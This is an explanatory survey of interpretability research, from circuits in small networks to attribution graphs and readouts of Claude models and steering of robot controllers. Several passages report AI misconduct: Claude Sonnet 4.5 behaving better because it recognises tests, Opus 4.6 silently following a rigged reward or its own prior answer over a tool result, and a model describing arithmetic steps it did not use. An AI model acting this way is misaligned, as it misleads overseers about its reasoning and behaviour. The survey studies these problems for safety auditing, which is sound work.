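They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could not search all of it, but they found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers that performed this task. If any circuit in the earlier layers works, the whole network has at least that many working circuits.

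Exclusive-or has only four input combinations, with one binary output each, so many rival explanations can fit it. The account of modular addition has to match 113 scores for each of 12,769 pairs, or about 1.4 million numbers, and the five-frequency formula explains 95% of their variance. Few unrelated explanations are likely to do so well. Tests that check only whether a circuit gives the right answers rule out far fewer explanations. Researchers still disagree about one step, which further experiments can settle.

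### Turning an explanation into a proof

A stricter test of an explanation is to use it to prove something about the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy the number that gets the most attention. The researchers used this explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for each network.

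Anyone can prove a network's exact accuracy without understanding it, by running it on all nearly 17 million possible inputs. A proof that uses an explanation should need far fewer calculations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore see such proofs as a way to measure an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. The table gives averages across the 151 networks.

| Method of proof | Approximate number of calculations | Proven accuracy |
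|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | at least 99.92% |
| Use the division into attention and copying | 34 million | at least 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how attention works | 2 million | at least 70.2% |

Further simplifications reduced the guarantee to about 28%, although the networks themselves were as accurate as before.

The guarantees weaken because a proof must cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose the right answer leads by 0.5, and ten unexplained parts of the network each raise or lower that lead by 0.1. If the signs are random, these effects mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.3, so the network is usually right. A proof that leaves the parts unexamined must cover the case where all ten lower the lead, by a total of 1.0, so it cannot guarantee the answer. In one case, Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices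 separately, and the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up.

Poor explanations also weaken the bounds. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was generally stronger for networks whose attention more closely matched the simplified description.

Yip and colleagues applied this approach to the hidden units in pizza networks. Earlier researchers had described the units' inputs and outputs, but not how the units turn one into the other. Yip and colleagues found that each unit contributes something like a thin rectangle under a curve. Together the rectangles approximate the area under the curve, which is proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). One integral can therefore describe what hundreds of units do together. They used this integral to prove, without running every input,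 that the approximation error was at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. The actual error was 3% to 5%.

### Why this network was tractable

The account of modular addition does well on all four tests of an explanation. It predicts the network's scores for unseen pairs, including the scores for wrong answers, and which removals will harm performance. It covers every possible input, though some details of the hidden units remain unexplained. It is also very short, since five frequencies and a few lines of trigonometry replace more than 220,000 weights. Its coverage may be lower for other designs. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five frequencies held 98.5% of the energy (the sum of squared values) in a transformer's embedding, but only about 75% in simpler networks without attention.

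The network was easier to explain because researchers could test it on every possible input and knew the right answer to each. It also did nothing but add, and weight decay had removed most of what it had memorised. A large language model can add too, but its weights are also used for many other tasks.

It probably helped most that mathematicians already understood modular addition and knew that waves were a natural way to describe it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows what can happen without the right description. When researchers used the waves that suit addition to examine networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number, they found every frequency and no clear method. After the numbers are reordered to suit multiplication, only a few frequencies remain.

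The new order comes from powers. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth power, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same result, since 2 × 6 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. The network multiplies by adding positions in this list, so it can use circles again. Researchers could always inspect the network's weights, but they had lacked the right way to look at them. Nobody has a theory of what the right way would be for recognising a cat or continuing a story.

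### Training networks to be easier to read

Another approach is to train a network with fewer connections. In an ordinary transformer, most units connect to many others, which makes any one path hard to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

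They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while preserving its performance on that task, fixing the removed parts at their average activity. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with similar overall ability. When they removed only the circuit and kept the rest of the network, performance on the task became much worse.

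The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One hidden unit detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. When the text is about to end, attention uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's signal to the output, which produces the matching mark.

Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets among ten symbols averages 0.2, so the circuit correctly predicts two closing brackets. If the list has two opening brackets among 40 symbols, the average is only 0.05, and the circuit wrongly predicts one. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the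 circuit, and the complete network made it on long lists. Ordinary networks of similar ability made it too.

That prediction is better evidence than the small size of the circuits. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacing parts with their average activity is an imperfect check, but the bracket mistake appeared in the intact network, on inputs the researchers had designed using their explanation.

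Sparse networks are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary networks of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models. Making a network sparser made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse, although using a larger network could improve both. The researchers had trouble keeping networks readable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in the small networks, explaining each of three selected circuits took about a day's work, and some nodes still served several functions.

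They also tried to use sparse networks to study ordinary ones. They trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with links that translate activity between them. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary network, the ordinary network became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect.

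A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that researchers could explain a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse transformers, far more than in ordinary networks. But the same weight can do different things in different circuits, so explaining weights one at a time does not yet explain how they work together. Gao and colleagues expect that explaining complex behaviour in this much detail would produce enormous circuits even if the method works well. They also say that more capable language models may do some tasks in ways that have no simple description.

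## A language model at work: what can be traced and what cannot

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a commercial language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. It adds numbers with the same weights it uses to write poems and discuss medical symptoms, and nobody trained it to have internal workings that are easy to understand. Like other language models, it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one new token at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how it produced particular tokens, including the answer to 36 + 59. To do this, they replaced part of the model with a simpler stand-in, so their results depend on how well the stand-in matches the original.

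### More features than units

Many hidden units in a language model respond to several unrelated things, so a list of what each unit responds to explains little. The usual explanation is superposition. The network packs more features into a layer than the layer has units, as overlapping directions in its activity. (A feature is a direction or pattern that researchers treat as one unit of meaning.)

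Two units can hold three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later unit reads a feature by multiplying each unit's activity by the corresponding number in the feature's direction and adding the results. When only A is active, the activity is (1, 0), so the reading is 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the other two. Setting negative values to zero removes both errors. When A and B are active together, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for A and B are only 0.5 each. When all three are active, they cancel out and the activity is (0, 0).

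Superposition therefore works well only if features are rarely active together. If each of the three is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about three inputs in 10,000. According to *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability*, a network can overlap rare features without performing worse. But someone who recorded only the first unit would see it rise with A and fall with B and C, and would not isolate any of the three features.

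A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the packing. Researchers record a layer's activity x on a large amount of text and train the autoencoder to copy it by way of a list of feature strengths, f:

f = max(0, Ex + b)

copy = Df

loss = |x − copy|² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

Training determines the values of E, b and D. The columns of D form a dictionary, in which each column has a fixed length and gives the direction of one feature. The first part of the loss penalises a poor copy, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. According to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the company's researchers extracted features this way from a one-layer transformer in 2023 and from a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in 2024.

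A low loss does not guarantee that the network uses the features in the dictionary. Suppose four units signal red, blue, circle and square, and every input is one coloured shape. A dictionary with those four features copies the activity for a red circle perfectly, using two features at strength 1, for a total of 2. A dictionary with features for "red circle", "red square", "blue circle" and "blue square" also copies it perfectly, but uses one feature at strength 1.41. The second dictionary therefore has the lower loss, even if later layers use colour and shape separately.

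Real layers have far more possible dictionaries than this. Training starts from random values, so two runs on the same activity can produce different dictionaries. This is another case of non-uniqueness, and we cannot determine which dictionary is closer to how the network works from how well each one reproduces the activity.

### A stand-in for the hidden units

A dictionary shows which features are active but not how one leads to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore used a transcoder, which learns to do the hidden units' job. It receives the same input as a layer's hidden units and predicts their output. In their version, a feature reads the activity at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

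a₁ = g(E₁x₁), a₂ = g(E₂x₂), and so on

predicted output of layer 3 = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here x₁ is the activity that reaches layer 1, a₁ holds the strengths of that layer's features, and g sets values below a threshold to zero. Training lowers the sum of the squared prediction error across all layers and a penalty for active features. The transcoder that Lindsey and colleagues used for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

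Researchers build a replacement model by replacing the hidden units with the transcoder. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts, which left out the easiest tokens. Because the replacement differs from the original so often, the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. If a layer's hidden units produce 10 and the features account for 7, an "error node" supplies the missing 3. The researchers also copy the attention weights and some scaling factors from the original model and hold them fixed.

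The corrected stand-in must give exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, because the error nodes correct every difference between them. The match is therefore not evidence that the two work in the same way.

With attention fixed, the direct effects of features on one another add up. Each effect is the strength of the sending feature times a weight. For example, a feature with strength 2 and a weight of 0.4 contributes 0.8 to the next feature. If another feature contributes −0.3 and an error node 0.2, the next feature receives a total of 0.7. An attribution graph shows all these contributions, from the prompt to the chosen token.

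Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. A program removes the least influential parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a graph that explains 20% less of the model's behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain, so researchers group features with similar meanings by hand and draw a much simpler diagram.

Because the graph describes the stand-in, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in the original model. Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

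### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The graph for 36 + 59 divides into two paths that run side by side.

| Path | What its features respond to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size | adding something near 57, then adding something near 36 to something near 60 | the sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | a number ending in 9, then adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 | the sum ends in 5 |

Later features combine the estimate of size with the last digit. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92 and the next closest, 85, is seven away, so the estimate can be off by several units without changing the answer. To find out what each feature responds to, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The feature for "6 plus 9" works like an entry in a memorised table, unlike the circles that the small network used for modular addition.

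Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude how it had got 95. Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. But the graph for this longer prompt contained the same features as before. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a different process. Nothing in training forces the explanation and the calculation to agree. Lipton had made a similar point about the reasons people give for their actions.

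The best evidence for the "6 plus 9" feature comes from text with no sums in it. The feature was active just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 1959 to the journal's volume number gives the year of publication, which for volume 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as the table of single-digit sums implies. An explanation based on plain arithmetic had therefore correctly predicted the effect of an intervention on a citation. It does not cover how the model comes to use addition in a citation, which Lindsey and colleagues leave to future work.

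### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they write that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. For example, they found features for a planned rhyme active before Claude began the second line of a couplet, but in only about half the poems they examined. They could not tell whether Claude had not planned the other rhymes or the transcoder had missed the features.

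The largest gap is attention. A graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why, because the researchers copied the attention weights instead of explaining them. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a model completes the acronym for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, although the acronym begins with its initial. The researchers suspect that it works mainly by directing attention. In July 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a way to add explanations of attention to the graphs.

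Error nodes leave another gap because they have no incoming connections, so we cannot trace a path back past one. Features also respond to more than their labels suggest. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas example responds to law and government in Texas. The legal part is irrelevant to finding the capital, but it could matter in another prompt, where someone relying on the label would make the wrong prediction.

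A graph can also show the wrong sequence of steps. Suppose a network's first layer computes p and its second computes q from p. Features in a cross-layer transcoder can write to later layers, so the transcoder can omit the feature for q and let the feature for p produce both outputs. This uses one active feature instead of two, so the training penalty on active features favours it. The graph then shows one step where the network takes two, and incorrectly implies that p would still have its full effect if the second layer were disabled. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this error in a small network with a known mechanism. It also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where transcoders with and without cross-layer connections sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

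Interventions catch some of these errors, but their agreement with the graph is not always informative. The procedure that Lindsey and colleagues used guarantees that changes to features in the earlier layers match the graph's direct effects, so the researchers rely most on changes in the model's final output, such as "Sacramento" and 1998.

Despite these problems, several groups have rebuilt the method for models whose weights anyone can download, according to Neuronpedia, a site for exploring the insides of models.

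### Simpler tools on practical tasks

A partial account could still be the best available tool for a practical job. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and then compared them with simpler methods. The team reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that the results were disappointing.

The researchers had expected a detector built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar kinds of text better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model.

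When researchers know what they want to detect, an ordinary probe has a large advantage over a detector built on an autoencoder's features, because they train the probe on labelled examples of it. The autoencoder's training has no such target, and its copy of the activity is never perfect. If the copy loses the relevant signal, the detector cannot find it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it often recognised that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activity that corresponded to this recognition by comparing its activity on a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

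Nanda's team still values sparse autoencoders for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as features that track whether a model has information about a person. Work on them continues, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduced a new variety in June. But the comparisons undermined the hope that a dictionary of features would make most other work on a model's internal workings easier.

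### Translating activity into text

In May 2026 researchers at Anthropic introduced a method that describes activity in ordinary sentences instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives the activity h from one layer at one token and writes a description, z, of less than 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and estimates the activity. Training lowers

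L = average of |h − R(z)|²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. The reconstructor learns from its errors in the usual way. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward when its description leads to a better estimate.

The formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early experiments the text did become garbled while the estimates improved. The researchers now begin by training both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, and they add a penalty that helps keep the descriptions readable. After this first stage the estimates explain about 30% to 40% of the variance in the activity, and full training raises this to between 60% and 80%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowers the figure only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their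 meaning rather than in a hidden pattern of words.

Researchers can test a description by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet about a carrot with the word "rabbit", and the description of its activity at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed every "rabbit" in the description to "mouse", changed related words such as "carrots" too, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two estimates to the model's activity. With a strong enough push, "rabbit" disappeared and the line usually ended in "mouse" or "house". But the researchers report that the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense.

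Another edit is better evidence because it did not contain the words the researchers hoped the model would produce. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the descriptions. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often. The original behaviour was fragile, however, and did not appear in the public version of the model.

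Descriptions can also reveal that a model is treating a task as a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this in 16% of trials of one test of destructive coding, on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in less than 1% of real conversations. The researchers counted a transcript if the description of any one of 50 sampled tokens referred to a test, so the percentages are more useful for comparing situations than as absolute rates. The percentages changed in the expected direction when the researchers made the tests more realistic or steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested.

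In a harder trial, an AI agent had to work out the hidden goal of a model that researchers had trained to behave badly. Without access to the training data, agents given the descriptions succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without them succeeded less than 3% of the time.

The main weakness is that the descriptions can include invented details. For the carrot couplet, one description quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims that did not fall during training. Claims about the general theme of a text were more reliable than specific details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. Researchers can check claims about the input by reading it, but they cannot check claims about the model's reasoning as directly.

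The method also requires a lot of computation. After the first stage, training the two copies for a model with 27 billion weights took a day and a half on 16 powerful processors. Each token's description is then several hundred tokens long, so it is impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Words the model is disposed to say

The Jacobian lens is much cheaper to use and gives a list of single words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, define it by asking how a small change in the activity at one layer would affect what the model says, now or later. For layer ℓ they compute

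J(ℓ) = average of ∂h_final / ∂h(ℓ)

which is a table of slopes. Each slope shows how much one part of the final layer's activity changes when one part of layer ℓ's activity changes slightly. The average covers 1,000 texts, and within each text it covers effects on the same token and all later ones. The lens is then

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ) × h))

J(ℓ) converts the activity h into the form the final layer uses, and norm rescales it. W, which is part of the model, gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The most probable tokens are those that this activity would tend to make the model say.

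Averaging separates this general tendency from a concept's use in one context. Suppose a direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in each of three texts, and the score of "8" by 3 in only one, a question about legs. The average increase is 2 for "spider" and 1 for "8", so the lens ranks "spider" first.

The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8". To test whether the model used this representation, they swapped it for "ant". They put the lens directions for the two words side by side in a matrix V, worked out how strongly each was present, and exchanged the strengths:

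c = V⁺h

new h = h + V(swapped c − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the two strengths even if the directions overlap. If "spider" has a strength of 5 and "ant" has a strength of 1, the swap changes these to 1 and 5 and leaves the part of the activity at right angles to both directions unchanged. After the swap, the model answered "6", the number of legs on an ant.

On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept worked in earlier layers than swapping the answers themselves. This suggests that the model uses the concept before computing the answer, and it counts against the possibility that the swaps work because the direction for "ant" already contains some of "6".

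These directions account for only a small part of the activity. In another experiment, the researchers used an ordinary probe to find a direction for each intermediate concept, then split it into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28% of trials, and on only 6% when the researchers stopped the change from spreading back into the lens directions. The size of a signal was a poor guide to its importance, as it was in the small network with an easy and a hard answer.

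The lens also misses a great deal. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the model's internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". The model then named Victor Hugo as a famous author in the passage's language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must have other representations of the language that the swap did not reach. The lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. It has directions only for concepts that fit in a single token, although the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases.

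Later work has improved the lens and questioned how far it applies. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some tokens contribute very noisy slopes to the average. Their version groups similar activity, computes separate slopes for each group and learns how much weight to give each one, which reveals intermediate steps more reliably. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* treats the lens directions as a useful approximation of the concepts a model works with. *J lens a failed replication on GPT 2* reports a failed attempt to reproduce the results on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model.

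### Useful without a mechanism

Neither the lens nor the natural language autoencoder explains how a model computes anything. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. This gives the order of the steps, but not how the model gets 21 from 4 and 17. The graph for 36 + 59 does offer an explanation of how a model adds two numbers. Because the autoencoder's verbaliser is itself a large network, nobody can tell which part of the model's activity led to a given sentence.

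Readouts that describe a model's internal states in words can be useful even when nobody knows how the model produces those states, as long as the readouts are right often enough and there is some way to check them. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The readouts showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian, and before any obvious cue in the text. This led Anthropic's researchers to suspect that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, without needing to know how the model detects a Russian speaker.

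A readout can also show researchers where to look for a mechanism. In one test, researchers had Opus 4.6 use a software tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The readout's descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this. It showed that features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still reading the question and influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

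On the four tests of an explanation, readouts do well on brevity and sometimes predict the effects of interventions. But they cover little of what a model does. They are also little help in predicting how it will respond to an unfamiliar input, because they describe a state and not the rule that produces the next one.

### Google DeepMind changes course

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Nanda's views had already moved in that direction. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, he suggested that detecting 90% of the concepts a model uses, 90% of the time, would still help if researchers combined it with other safeguards. The team now chooses a practical problem, tries the simplest methods first and measures success on a task, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained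 into a model.

The team gives several reasons besides its results with sparse autoencoders. Superposition can spread a feature across several layers, and the errors in the copies show no sign of disappearing. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts may compensate, which hides what the first part did. Models also increasingly rely on long written reasoning and outside tools, so a single token is a small part of what needs explaining. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that very capable AI will arrive much sooner. It does not argue that all reverse-engineering should stop.

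Anthropic's researchers used natural language autoencoders in their pre-deployment safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The descriptions these autoencoders produce can be wrong, so the researchers try to confirm their findings with other methods before fully trusting them.

Many researchers still pursue complete reverse-engineering. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates the equivalent of 100 to 200 people working full time, and lists Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse transformers. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that measuring success on practical tasks will gradually drive out research aimed at understanding. Studying a model's insides takes more resources than treating the model as a black box, so the post expects research on the insides to survive only if it beats black-box methods on those tasks,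 whether or not it explains anything. The post criticises natural language autoencoders in particular, because a verbaliser may invent the reasoning that researchers want to monitor.

The argument for waiting for a complete account is strongest when researchers need to know that something is absent. If a readout shows a hidden motive, they can look for other evidence of it, but if it shows none, the model may still have one in a form that the method cannot put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model that might be unable to describe its own secret trigger for bad behaviour, even though mechanistic methods could detect it. A complete account of the mechanism would let researchers rule out such a trigger. Attribution graphs cannot yet do this, and Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2025 that their method would very likely miss important computations. To justify waiting,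 supporters of a complete account would need to show that their methods are overcoming this limitation faster than the models are changing.

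## A robot controller: from camera image to arm movement

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the black bowl on the plate", and produces the movements of a robot arm. Engineers start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it to imitate demonstrations, usually recorded while a person operated the arm. The trained model connects sensors to motors, as a nervous system does, and anyone with the weights can inspect all of it. Since 2025, researchers have been adapting methods for studying language models to these robot models. With these methods, they can make an arm carry a toy at a lower height or hover over a bowl, but nobody appears to have traced a complete path from the pixels to a motor command.

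### From pixels to a movement

An and Ha (2026), in *Decodable Targets but Incorrect Actions*, describe the stages of one such model, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7:

1. An image encoder turns the picture from each of two cameras, one beside the robot and one on its wrist, into 64 tokens.
2. A vision-language model combines these with the tokens of the instruction.
3. A four-layer adapter prepares the result for a separate action module.
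4. The action module, a 32-layer transformer, also receives the current state of the robot's joints. It starts from random numbers and refines them in four steps into a "chunk" of 40 consecutive actions.
5. The robot carries out the first 16 actions. The cameras then take new pictures and the cycle repeats.

To train an action module like this, a program mixes a demonstrated chunk of actions, A, with random noise, ε. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) gives the mixture as

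(1 − τ) × ε + τ × A

where τ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all action). The module learns to predict the change that leads from the noise to the action, A − ε. Suppose a chunk were a single number, the noise were −0.6 and the right movement were 1.0. The predicted change would be 1.6, and four steps of a quarter each would take the number from −0.6 through −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 to 1.0. In practice the module makes a new prediction at every step.

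OpenVLA, an older model, has no separate action module and instead outputs each action as seven tokens, the way a language model outputs words. Three tokens specify the hand's movement, three specify its rotation and one specifies whether the gripper opens or closes. Each token stands for one of 256 bins. If the hand can move up to 5 centimetres either way in one step, each bin covers about 0.4 millimetres, and a movement of 1.2 centimetres falls into bin 158, counting from 0.

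### Turning up "slow"

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, introduced a way to steer these models through their internal activity. They used the fact that a layer of hidden units adds the following to the model's activity:

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

Here aᵢ is how active unit i is for the current input, and wᵢ is a fixed list of numbers. Each wᵢ has the same form as the activity from which the model produces its output, so the researchers could calculate which tokens each wᵢ makes more likely. For one unit in the vision-language model on which the robot model π₀ is built, the top tokens included "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys". After robot training, the model produced only actions, but the top tokens for many units still formed recognisable groups of words.

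The researchers selected groups of units whose words suggested a concept such as "fast" or "slow", and held their activity at a chosen value while the robot worked. A unit that normally contributed 0.3w might then contribute 10w at every step, regardless of the camera images.

In simulation, they tested OpenVLA on ten long household tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, running each task ten times. The hand moved about 28% further on average with the "fast" units than with the "slow" units, and 149% further in the best setting. The effect ranged from −0.09 to 1.42 standard deviations, so in at least one setting the choice of units made almost no difference.

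They also tested π₀-FAST, a model with 3 billion weights, on a real UR5 arm. They first trained it on 75 demonstrations of carrying a toy penguin at various heights and 120 of carrying a toy seal at various speeds, without labelling the heights or speeds. Over ten runs of each condition, activating the "low" units produced the lowest paths, and activating the "slow" units produced the slowest movements. Activating the "high" units, the "fast" units or random units made little difference. Adding a word such as "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect than steering.

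To compare the conditions fairly, however, the researchers had the robot carry out only the unsteered actions. They calculated the steered speeds from the actions that the steered model predicted for the same images. This isolates the direct effect of steering but does not show what would happen if the robot acted on the steered commands and saw the results.

The method also failed on another robot with a different concept. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, applied it to π₀.₅, a later model from the company Physical Intelligence, on a Mobile ALOHA arm. They activated units associated with "red" or "yellow" while telling the robot to approach coloured chips. The results overlapped with those from activating random units. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better.

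### Why movements are harder to explain than words

A language model's features can often be named from the words they promote or the texts that activate them. In a robot controller, bin 158 means little unless you know where the hand is and what is in front of it, and the output of a separate action module has no vocabulary. Researchers therefore have to match the controller's features to events, such as a grasp, in recordings of the robot.

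The robot's movements also change what its cameras see next. Suppose steering pushes the hand 1 centimetre to the right at every step, and the model responds to each new image by removing half of the existing error. Then

next error = 0.5 × error + 1 cm

and the error settles at 2 centimetres. Without the correction, it would reach 20 centimetres after 20 steps. The size of a steering effect therefore depends on the whole loop of model, robot and scene, and a weak effect may mean only that the model corrected for it.

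Errors can also grow from step to step. If an unfamiliar view made the model's error a fifth larger at each step, 1 millimetre would become 38 millimetres after 20 steps. Even a small change inside the model can be enough to cause failure. When Jin and colleagues replaced the activity of one OpenVLA layer with a sparse autoencoder's copy that captured 99.9% of the variance, the success rate fell from 68% to zero. Small errors can change which bin the model selects, and in most failures the arm came almost to a stop. The next image was then nearly the same as the last, so the model produced another near-zero movement. The same procedure barely affected π₀.₅, whose output is continuous and shifts only slightly when its activity changes slightly.

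The rest of the robot also affects the movement. A conventional controller usually turns the model's commands into motor currents, and a closing gripper can push a slightly misplaced cup into line. As with the virtual fly, success can therefore hide errors in the commands. The cause of a failure can also be unclear. When a gripper closes short of a bowl, a video does not show whether the model got the bowl's position wrong or began to close the gripper too soon.

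### Features for grasping and carrying

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) matched features to recordings by eye. Of the 120 features they sampled from π₀.₅ and OpenVLA, 95 corresponded to a recognisable event or scene. One was active when the gripper was above an object, just before a grasp. When they added it throughout a task, the arm hovered over the object and did not pick it up. Another was active while the arm carried something, and adding it sent the arm straight to the destination without the object.

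Most features seemed to be much narrower. When π₀.₅ had trained on LIBERO, a classifier labelled 97% of the features in its vision-language part as memorised, meaning tied to particular episodes or scenes. The figure was 89% after training on a more varied collection of real robot recordings. The classifier had learned from only 30 hand-labelled features per dataset, so the comparison between datasets is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

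Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, attribute much of the apparent memorisation to Swann's team averaging the activity of all the tokens in each frame before looking for features. Ahmed's team analysed each token separately. They also drew up a list of concepts in advance, assigned names to features by a fixed rule and kept a name only if it still fitted on new episodes. In OpenVLA, they tested features for 14 kinds of motion by holding one feature at a high value. For 12 of the 14, the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named way rose from 0–25% to 92–100%. Random features of equal strength did not steer the arm.

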